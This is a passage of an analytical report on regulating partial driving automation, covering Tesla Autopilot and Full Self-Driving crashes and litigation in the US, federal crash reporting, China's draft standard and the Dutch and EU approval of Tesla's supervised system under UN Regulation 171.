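As Xiaomi's log illustrates, outsiders depend on the manufacturer to learn what happened in a crash. The draft addresses this problem with rules for what the data recorder stores, how investigators can read it and how well it withstands a crash. Durability matters because the fire left little of the SU7 beyond parts such as its steel chassis (Fortune, 2025). Some experts quoted by 南方都市报 also wanted carmakers to upload braking and takeover records immediately, with a third party keeping them.

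The public record contains little about what the industry objected to. In mid-2025, the drafters asked 137 organisations in a working group for comments and received 1,764 from 64 of them. According to the explanatory notes, the drafters discussed the main points and revised the text, but the section on "major disagreements" lists none. Carmakers helped write the draft, so they may have settled their objections before that stage.

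Lin Zhigui, a senior engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, told 中国新闻周刊 that assisted driving makes driving safer if people use it normally and know its limits. The Anhui crash shows why knowing the limits is hard, since a driver might learn of one only two seconds before reaching it. Lin also expected carmakers to add map data on roadworks to their systems, which could warn drivers much earlier if the maps are up to date.

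The drafters gave carmakers time to adapt, estimating that software changes take three months to a year and new hardware, such as a recorder, about two years. Under the draft, newly approved models must meet every requirement except data recording from 1 January 2027, and must also record data from 2028. Models that already have approval get an extra year for each step. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports the same final deadlines in the April 2026 version. Carmakers could therefore keep selling existing models without the recorder until the end of 2028.

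## Tesla crashes in the United States: override, blame and reporting

In the United States, unlike in China, most scrutiny of partial automation comes after a crash, from investigators, regulators and juries. Two fatal Tesla crashes, seven years apart, posed the same difficulty for them because in each the system was on while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system at the time. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The two-lane rural road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran through the junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into a couple standing beside it, killing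 Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides accepted. Off motorways, the cruise control would not exceed 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee went faster by pressing the accelerator, but never pressed it by more than 20%. Autosteer stayed on, so he set the speed while the car steered. In blended control, the driver and the car would both have acted on the same control. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

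Sixty-six seconds before the crash, about 1.8 km away at that speed, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The next alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off for no recorded reason. This alert was only visual, and McGee was looking at the floor. Even a driver who saw it and reacted in 1.5 seconds would have had only 4 m left to brake.

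The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Warning about every vehicle parked beyond a T-junction would annoy drivers who were about to turn, but the software could warn only those who had not slowed down for the turn. Slowing from 100 to 20 km/h at a gentle 3 m/s² takes about 123 m, while a driver who responds to an alarm by braking hard needs about 97 m to stop. If a car had not begun to slow 123 m before the junction, the software would still have almost a second to sound an alarm early enough for the driver to stop.

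A driver can accept responsibility and still count on the car as a backup. McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping for signs was his job, but also that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle "and not hit it".

In the three months he had owned the car, the driver had received 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot when a driver ignores its warnings to pay attention. He often cleared them by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive, so they don't seem to have taught him to watch the road. On the day of the crash he had received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second.

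### Katy, Texas, 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's newer partial automation, went straight on at a T-junction in Katy, near Houston. It crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using automated driving assistance. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, replied publicly that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash.

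The two accounts are compatible. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit.

| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot, intended for motorways and similar roads | Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usable on residential streets |
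| Accelerator | Up to 20% | 100% |
| Speed | 100 km/h | More than 113 km/h |
| What the system was still doing | Steering, until 1.65 s before impact | Engaged but overridden; NTSB has not said whether it was steering |
| Alerts | A message about braking 66 s before impact, then a visual alert at 1.65 s | Not yet reported |
| What the driver believed | That the car would stop for a parked vehicle | Unknown, beyond his statement that the system was on |

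A light, steady press on the accelerator suggests that the driver wants to go a little faster than the system allows, while a press to the floor suggests that the driver wants full power or has mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The Next Web (2026) raises the possibility of a pedal mistake in its coverage of a lawsuit against Tesla over the crash. A driver who makes that mistake may press harder as the car speeds up, and has little time to notice the error. At an average acceleration of 5 m/s², a car goes from 30 to 70 mph in 3.6 seconds and travels about 80 m.

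Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, Covering Katy reports. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA has opened its own special investigation.

*Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), a Marquette University Law School blog post that a law professor wrote before the NTSB reported, points out that both cars left the road and hit a large, visible object, and suggests that the same fault may have recurred. The NTSB's finding that the Texas driver had pressed the accelerator fully makes a shared fault less likely, but doesn't settle whether the car should have accelerated. Letting software block the driver is easier to justify when the driver is flooring the accelerator towards a house than in most other cases.

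### The Benavides verdict

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

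Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together make up its one-third share of about $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and are not reduced to match Tesla's share of the fault. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiff in that case was the driver, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had accepted no warnings and could not have supervised the car.

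Florida law lets a jury find a design defective under either of two tests. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unsafe. The jury judges the design against the technology of the time, in this case 2019.

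The plaintiffs argued that the Model S should have had three things:

- a map-based restriction to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for
- a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. They repeatedly showed jurors video of what the car had detected, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*.

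Tesla (2025) replied, in a motion to overturn the verdict, that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in the world would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go. It said tests of the most advanced 2019 vehicles supported this, and that the plaintiffs' experts had named no comparable car with all three features. However, a car with only one or two of the features could still show that those were practical.

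*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed in support of Tesla, adds that cars that brake for objects outside their lane would brake needlessly more often, which can lead to rear-end crashes. It also objects that the plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs these features, so Tesla would have faced less risk of liability by offering no driver assistance.

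The objection about braking is sound, for the reasons that apply to any radar or camera that has to detect a stopped car. The objection to singling out Autopilot is weaker, because Autosteer, like BlueCruise, prevents the drift that would make a distracted driver look up. A carmaker that adds it therefore has a reason to add better monitoring too.

Causation was the harder part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter suspensions Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day. Tesla called this speculative. But a longer suspension depended less on new technology than the plaintiffs'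 other proposals, since the car already counted strikeouts and disabled Autopilot after each one.

The evidence that drivers misunderstood Autopilot was mixed as well. NHTSA had called the name misleading, but Cummings acknowledged that she had no data showing that it confused users. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Most drivers evidently understood that it could not, but 7% is a lot of people if they act on their mistaken belief.

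Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending there in the summer. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

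| Possible outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $43m | $200m | $243m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensatory, the states' fallback | $43m | $128m | $170m |
| Tesla's fallback if it remains liable: lower compensatory damages, and punitive damages no higher than those | $23m | $23m | $46m |
| Tesla's first request if it remains liable: lower compensatory damages and no punitive damages | $23m | $0 | $23m |
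| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla may have a better chance on punitive damages than on liability. In 2025 a Florida state appeals court ruled out punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot case, brought by the family of Jeremy Banner, and Tesla argues that the evidence in that case was materially identical. A court could accept that argument and still leave Tesla responsible for a third of the harm.

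### Cars that stopped in live lanes

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died in separate crashes after their cars stopped in motorway lanes and other vehicles hit the cars from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Both cars were 2020 Model 3s. One stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 pm on 6 October, and a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. The other stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October, and a pickup ran into the back of it.

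Tesla's reports list driver assistance as verified to be engaged and the speed as 0 mph. The public does not know why the cars stopped. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The software may have stopped the car because the driver was not responding, as BlueCruise can do and China's draft standard requires.
- It may have braked for an obstacle that was not there and then failed to move off.
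- The driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down.

The third is possible even if the system was described as "engaged", because NHTSA's reporting order covers any system that was on within 30 seconds of impact. A car travelling at 105 km/h and braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 10 seconds. If its driver had switched the system off by braking, and the car had then stood still for 15 seconds before the impact, the order would still cover the crash.

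The car's logs of alerts, detected objects and brake pedal use could probably show whether the driver was unresponsive, the car detected a false obstacle, or the driver braked. But Tesla redacted the description of each crash, which is where an explanation would normally appear.

If the software did stop for an unresponsive driver, it kept the car from carrying on and possibly hitting something, but stopping in a live lane created the same kind of hazard as the Honda in San Antonio. Pulling onto the hard shoulder would be safer, but the system would have to change lanes without supervision.

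### Red lights and sleeping drivers

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas committing traffic violations, such as running red lights, while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The investigation began with 58 reports. The true number of violations is probably much larger, because most don't cause a crash, and people rarely report those. The reports can still expose a fault before it causes a fatal crash.

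Drivers also find it hard to supervise the system at a red light. A car approaching at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 m/s², should start braking 32 m before the line. If the driver waits until then to see whether it does, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², the car will cross the line at about 21 km/h. To stop in time, the driver has to decide to brake before the system has made any visible mistake. A driver who did that at every light would get little benefit from the system, and one whose car had stopped correctly at the last 500 lights would be unlikely to try.

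NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and, if the evidence warrants it, escalates to an engineering analysis, which can lead it to seek a recall. Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* reports that in March 2026 the agency escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Since 2024 the agency has also been investigating how the system performs in poor visibility, so the escalation may not concern traffic violations. In June 2026 TechSpot reported that a broad defect investigation of the system was still under way.

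The agency has faced questions about driver monitoring too. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary in September 2026, asking for answers by the end of the month. He asked whether sunglasses or a covered lens can stop a Tesla's cabin camera from monitoring the driver. He also objected to a prompt that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", which invites them to rely on the system when they are least able to supervise it.

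The letter followed an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. Some owners get around the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves.

The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how common sleeping at the wheel is, because people choose what to post, some clips may be staged, and most drivers who doze off don't film themselves. One owner, who admitted to sleeping while the system drove, told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This is complacency, and it suggests that more reliable automation will need stricter monitoring.

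### What "engaged" means in the federal reports

The public learns about these crashes largely through NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact and someone died (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). They must also report some less serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag deploys.

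The 30-second window stops a manufacturer from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before it. Without the window, the Key Largo crash might not count, since Autopilot had switched off 1.65 seconds earlier. But a car at 110 km/h covers more than 900 m in 30 seconds, and the driver may have been in full control for most of that distance. A report that the system was "engaged" is therefore a reason to investigate a crash, but it doesn't establish who or what was driving at impact. In the Texas crash, for example, the system was engaged while the driver held the accelerator to the floor.

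Lambert's example is a crash in New Jersey on 22 August 2026. A 2021 Tesla Model Y crossed the central reservation, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and press coverage did not mention driver assistance. Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". The police may still be right, because the report doesn't show whether the driver had taken over before the crash. Without the order, possibly nobody outside Tesla would have known to ask whether driver assistance played a part.

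Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information. In the two cases of stopped cars, Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version and the field that records whether the car was within the system's intended operating area. NHTSA can read the full reports, but outsiders often cannot even tell whether a car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. The software version may be of some use to a competitor, but the commercial value of concealing why a car stopped on a motorway is less clear.

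Even complete reports would not give a crash rate, because the order does not collect the distance people drive with each system on. Suppose one manufacturer reports 50 crashes and another reports 10. If drivers covered 1,000 million km with the first system and 100 million km with the second, the second has twice as many crashes per kilometre. If its maker also hears about only half of its crashes, its true rate is four times that of the first. Ford's late discovery of the San Antonio crash shows that a manufacturer can be unaware of a crash. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send crash data will find more crashes and so look worse.

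NHTSA's special crash investigations have the same limitation. Reuters counts nearly 50 since 2016 into Tesla crashes where driver assistance was suspected to be in use, with about two dozen deaths reported. The agency picks unusual or important crashes for these investigations, so the count partly reflects what its staff chose to examine.

### Tesla's own comparison

For years Tesla has published a Vehicle Safety Report, which compares how far its cars travel per crash with and without Autopilot and presents Autopilot as much safer. More recently it has published similar figures for Full Self-Driving. These figures account for distance, the main thing missing from the federal counts, but a fair comparison also needs similar roads, cars and drivers.

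Suppose that Autopilot had no effect on safety at all, and that Teslas crashed once every 4 million km on motorways and once every million km elsewhere. If drivers did 90% of their Autopilot distance on motorways but only 30% of their other driving there, the averages would be:

| | Share of distance on motorways | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 90% | 3.1 million km |
| Without Autopilot | 30% | 1.3 million km |

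Autopilot would appear 2.4 times as safe just because of where people used it. This objection applies less to Full Self-Driving, which people also use in towns. But drivers can still switch it off in snow or heavy traffic, so the most difficult driving is counted as driving without the system. Comparing Teslas with the average American car adds another bias, because the average car is older and less likely to have automatic emergency braking.

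Tesla also defines a crash with the system on more narrowly than NHTSA does. It counts crashes in which the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If the system steers toward a hazard and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, the federal order covers the crash, but Tesla's figures count it as a manual driving crash.

Supervision also affects the result. When a driver stops the car from running a red light, the distance still counts towards the system's record, even though the driver prevented the crash. The figures therefore measure the driver and the system together. That is the right measure for a supervised system, but it can't show that the system would be as safe with a less attentive driver.

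Tesla could publish a much better comparison from the data it collects. It could report crashes per kilometre with the system on and off for the same cars, broken down by road type, weather and time of day, and use the 30-second window. It could also compare drivers who have the system with similar drivers who don't, counting all of their driving. That would include any crashes that happen with the system off because drivers have become less attentive or less skilled. Outside researchers would need access to the underlying records, including those Tesla now redacts, to check the results.

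## Tesla's supervised system in Europe: approval under UN Regulation 171

American regulators mostly examine partial automation after a crash, but in Europe Tesla needed a public authority's approval before customers could use Full Self-Driving (Supervised). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to allow it throughout the bloc.

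### Approval before sale

Under *type approval*, a manufacturer gives a national authority a representative vehicle and technical documents, and the authority checks them against the rules. If it approves them, the manufacturer can sell any number of vehicles of that type. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, including driver assistance systems. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the regulator relies mainly on recalls.

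Type approval rules still apply after cars are sold. The manufacturer must tell the authority about every change to the approved type, and the authority decides whether the change needs new tests. The authority can also withdraw the approval if production cars don't match the approved type.

This arrangement requires the manufacturer to show that its system is safe before it is approved, which can keep a dangerous system off the road but can also delay a useful one. The authority must decide before many ordinary drivers have used the system, when rare failures may not have appeared and drivers have not had time to become complacent. Europe therefore needs good crash reporting as much as the United States does.

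### What the regulation requires

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that the EU and many other countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers partial automation, under the name "driver control assistance systems". The regulation took effect on 22 September 2024. The details below come from the original version, which UNECE has since amended.

The regulation has three levels of requirement. A system that "shall" do something must always do it. A system that "shall aim to" do something may sometimes fail. When a system "shall be designed to" do something, the authority judges the design more than the results. If a system fails to meet a requirement at either of the two weaker levels, the manufacturer has to show why the system is still free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would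 pose in comparable situations.

UN Regulation 171 requires a system to "aim to" avoid collisions, so hitting a stopped vehicle while the system is on does not automatically breach the regulation.

The manufacturer must also list the conditions the system can't handle, such as certain weather or road types. The system must aim to detect these conditions, but it isn't required to detect all of them. When it detects one, it must tell the driver and withdraw its help in a controllable way. If it can't detect one of them, the manufacturer must explain to the authority why that is safe. A cut-off like the one in Ford's cruise control, which ignored stationary cars when the driver's car was going faster than 105 km/h, would at least have to go through this process.

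The rules on starting the system are stricter. It must be off whenever the car starts, and it may help only while the driver is belted in and both the monitoring and emergency braking work. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift 5 kg. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control, but the system may stay active, as it did in the Key Largo crash.

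### Hands, eyes and the absent driver

The system must monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, it must respond no later than these times, counted from the start of the lapse:

| Lapse | First request | Stronger request | Order to take control | Response to an absent driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s |
| Hands off, eyes on the road | 10 s | 20 s | Not required | 30 s |
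| Hands off, gaze not confirmed | 5 s | 15 s | Not required | 25 s |

The last column shows when the car starts to bring itself to a safe stop. China's draft standard has the same times for a driver whose hands are off the wheel but whose eyes are on the road. For a driver who is looking away, it allows five more seconds before the car begins the stop. At 120 km/h, a car covers 600 m in the 18 seconds that the UN regulation allows.

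On motorways, a system that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane before stopping, if it can do so safely. This reduces the danger of stopping in a lane with moving traffic.

As in BlueCruise, a look at the road can count as renewed attention after only 0.2 seconds. But UNECE also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by keeping the warning on until the driver has looked at the road for longer. That addresses the pattern in San Antonio, though the regulation doesn't limit the total time a driver may spend looking away. UNECE also acknowledges that monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

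The penalty for ignoring the warnings is mild. The regulation requires a manufacturer to lock the driver out of the system only after the car has begun an emergency stop more than once, and the lockout ends when the driver restarts the car. China's draft requires a lockout of at least 30 minutes after a single stop.

### Names and incident reports

A manufacturer may not describe the system in a way that would mislead consumers about its abilities or level of automation. According to the regulation's introduction, marketing should also avoid terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. How strict this is in practice depends on whether an authority objects.

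Manufacturers must notify the authority of any crash they learn of in which someone needed medical help or an airbag deployed, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The American order uses 30 seconds, so it covers some crashes after a takeover that the UN regulation does not.

The UN's yearly reports must include the distance driven with the system active, which the American reports lack, so the authority can calculate a crash rate. They also cover how often cars had to respond to an absent driver, and the share of the distance on which drivers had set a speed above the limit. However, the reporting rules do not require anyone to publish these figures.

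### The EU's distraction warning

The EU has a separate rule, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590, for warning drivers who look away for too long, whether or not the car has partial automation. It has applied to new types of vehicle since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set two thresholds:

| Speed | Longest look down before a warning |
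|---|---|
| 20 km/h or more | 6 s |
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s |

Difficult conditions for the camera can add 1.5 seconds to either time limit. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or something the driver can feel. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

Only looks more than about 30° below eye level count. If a screen is 70 cm in front of the driver's eyes, looking at any part of it less than 40 cm below eye level doesn't count. Neither would looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver held an object.

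The rule also leaves out repeated short glances and distraction without a change of gaze. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 13.7.2023* explains that the technology was still immature. The Commission plans to adopt requirements covering more kinds of distraction by July 2027. Until then, a driver could repeatedly look down at a low screen for three seconds and up for one without ever getting a warning.

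Manufacturers may let the distraction warning switch off while partial automation with its own driver monitoring is running. At 120 km/h, a driver who is steering by hand and looks down must get a warning within 3.5 seconds, during which the car travels 117 m. With partial automation, the limit can be five seconds, or 167 m of travel. The longer limit makes some sense because the car keeps its lane and the UN monitoring covers looks in every direction away from the road. But drivers supervising the system also have the least reason to look up without a warning.

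### An exemption for new technology

Tesla's system did not fully comply with Regulation 171. MarkLines' *Tesla completes final vehicle testing phase for full self-driving (Supervised)* reports that when Tesla finished its vehicle tests in March 2026, it said it had applied for approval under the regulation "+ Article 39 exemptions".

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law is a route to approval for technology that existing rules don't allow. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system must be as safe as one that complies with those rules. One country can grant a provisional approval for its own territory. The European Commission then drafts a decision for the whole EU, and the member states vote on it. In the meantime, other countries may recognise the provisional approval. RDW says that Ford's BlueCruise also got its European approval through Article 39.

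RDW's public explanations do not list the exemptions, but one clear difference is that drivers may take their hands off the wheel. The original regulation requires the system to ask drivers to put their hands back after ten seconds at most. Later amendments are looser. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, describes a proposal to let systems withhold that request on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. In January, a UNECE working party endorsed new rules that also let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres only on motorways.

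Tesla's approval goes further because it covers city streets as well as motorways, according to World Auto Forum's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. In a city, pedestrians and cyclists can leave a driver much less time to get their hands back on the wheel.

### What RDW tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, says the authority spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads and made more than 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km that test vehicles had driven in Europe with the system. It compared these vehicles with recent Teslas that didn't have the system, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

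This is far more scrutiny than any American authority gave the system before its release. But RDW has not published the results of the comparison, including the number of crashes in each group, or explained how it allowed for differences in roads and drivers. People driving test vehicles may also supervise more carefully than customers who have used the system for months, so even a sound comparison could be weak evidence about complacency.

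RDW has also changed its conclusion. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe as" them. Both times it gave the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. But the comparison RDW describes involved only Teslas, so it can't support either claim about other manufacturers' systems.

RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 km per car in a little over two months. This is low for a car's total driving, so the figure probably counts only distance driven with the system on.

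How reassuring this is depends on what counts as relevant, which RDW doesn't define. If *N* km pass without a certain kind of event, then with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 / N

For 24 million km, that is one event per 8 million km. If the absence of relevant incidents means no crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, it is good early evidence, because ordinary cars probably have such crashes more often than that. The distance is much too short to assess the risk of deaths. If ordinary cars have one fatal crash per 200 million km, even a system five times as dangerous would have a 55% chance of driving 24 million km without one.

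More distance will help, and RDW has temporarily required Tesla to report every month instead of every year.

### The sealed file

RDW says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Regulation 171 allows for this secrecy. The manufacturer gives the authority a formal set of documents but can keep the detailed safety analysis, including its study of hazards and foreseeable misuse, at its own premises, where the authority may inspect it when deciding on the approval. The manufacturer has to keep the analysis for ten years after production ends.

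RDW could publish a summary of results such as the number of crashes per million kilometres and how long drivers took to put their hands back on the wheel, without revealing how the software works. Software designs, and perhaps test methods, deserve more protection because a competitor could copy them.

### A lower speed margin and a new name

Under Regulation 171, a system must not let the driver set a default margin above the speed limit. A driver may choose a higher speed for the road they are on, but the system must slow down when it detects a limit below the chosen speed. Even so, Tesla's system originally let drivers set a margin of up to 50%.

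On 3 November 2026, RDW said it had approved a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%, one of several changes Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Jakobi adds that the margin now resets to zero whenever the car starts, so it is arguably no longer a default.

The table shows how far a car travels before stopping if the driver has to brake, assuming the usual 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s².

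| Speed limit | Stopping distance at the limit | With a 10% margin | With a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 50 km/h | 35 m | 40 m | 62 m |
| 80 km/h | 69 m | 79 m | 129 m |

The cut makes a large difference, but speeding by 10% still matters in a town. If a car travelling at 50 km/h could just stop in time for a pedestrian, one travelling at 55 km/h would hit her at about 30 km/h, and one travelling at 75 km/h would hit her at about 71 km/h. The EU requires speed assistance to discourage drivers from speeding, so it is odd to approve a system that can speed for them, even slightly.

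Tesla also made the attention warnings come earlier. Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, which mostly affects those on German motorways without a speed limit and those who go slightly over the limit on 130 km/h roads.

The system's new name is Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW says the name will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers. It describes the system more accurately than "Full Self-Driving", which RDW accepted in April with the word "Supervised" added.

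### The case for and against

ETSC, the road-safety campaign group, sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objects mainly to RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". ETSC cites the IIHS research that found no convincing benefit from partial automation beyond emergency braking and lane departure prevention.

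That evidence is public, but it is indirect because it comes from older, hands-on systems. It shows that RDW needs evidence for its claim, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

ETSC also asked how the car determines that a driver's hands are "available" when they are not on the wheel, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone. RDW has said that sensors check whether the hands are available, but not how they do so or how often they are wrong. The question about phones is important because of the Philadelphia crash.

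ETSC also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and how it had assessed overreliance over weeks or months of use. In its June explanation, RDW mentions heavy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather, but it doesn't mention darkness or address how it assessed overreliance over time.

ETSC also pointed to the American investigations into red-light violations and poor visibility. RDW had already said that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, American crashes and Tesla's American safety statistics are both weak evidence about the safety of the European version. Tesla's comparison of crashes with the system on and off is also flawed. Some lessons from America still apply in Europe, because drivers in both places have to supervise software that is usually right.

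ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also objects to the procedure, in which a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads throughout the EU based on one country's approval. Member states can still investigate for themselves. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), said in June that it was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. RDW has not said how much of its 1.8 million km of data came from each country, so it is unclear how much was driven on snow.

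France at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form because of concerns about speed and driver monitoring, and in September it announced its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout there and a prompt response to drivers' feedback. Tesla's changes address both of France's original concerns, at least in part. The minister's reported statement includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests or the changes persuaded him.

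The strongest public evidence in this dispute therefore concerns other systems, while most of the evidence about Tesla's European system is in RDW's files. RDW may have been right to approve the system, but outsiders have little evidence with which to check its decision.

### The vote on 15 December

The Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, which includes all 27 EU member states, decides whether to approve the system. Approval requires the support of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting.

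Twelve countries have approved the system nationally. Italy is the largest of them, and Germany is not among them. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, puts their share of the EU's population at about 28.7%. A country that has approved the system at home need not vote for it in Brussels, but suppose that all twelve do:

| Countries in favour | Number | Share of population |
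|---|---|---|
| The twelve | 12 | 29% |
| With France | 13 | 44% |
| With France and Germany | 14 | 63% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

Even with the votes of France and Germany, Tesla would fall just short on both counts, though one or two more countries could be enough. Without Germany's vote, it would need countries with more than half of the remaining population. Germany was among the countries that pressed for the changes, but how it will vote is not yet public.

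As of 4 December there was no result. The draft agenda lists the item "with possible vote", so the committee could postpone the decision again. According to Jakobi, a letter from the Commission says that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders on 3 December that he expected approval in the EU and China within the month.

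Approval by the committee would let Tesla offer the system in all 27 EU countries. If the committee rejects the system, the existing national approvals, including the Dutch one, will lapse after six months.
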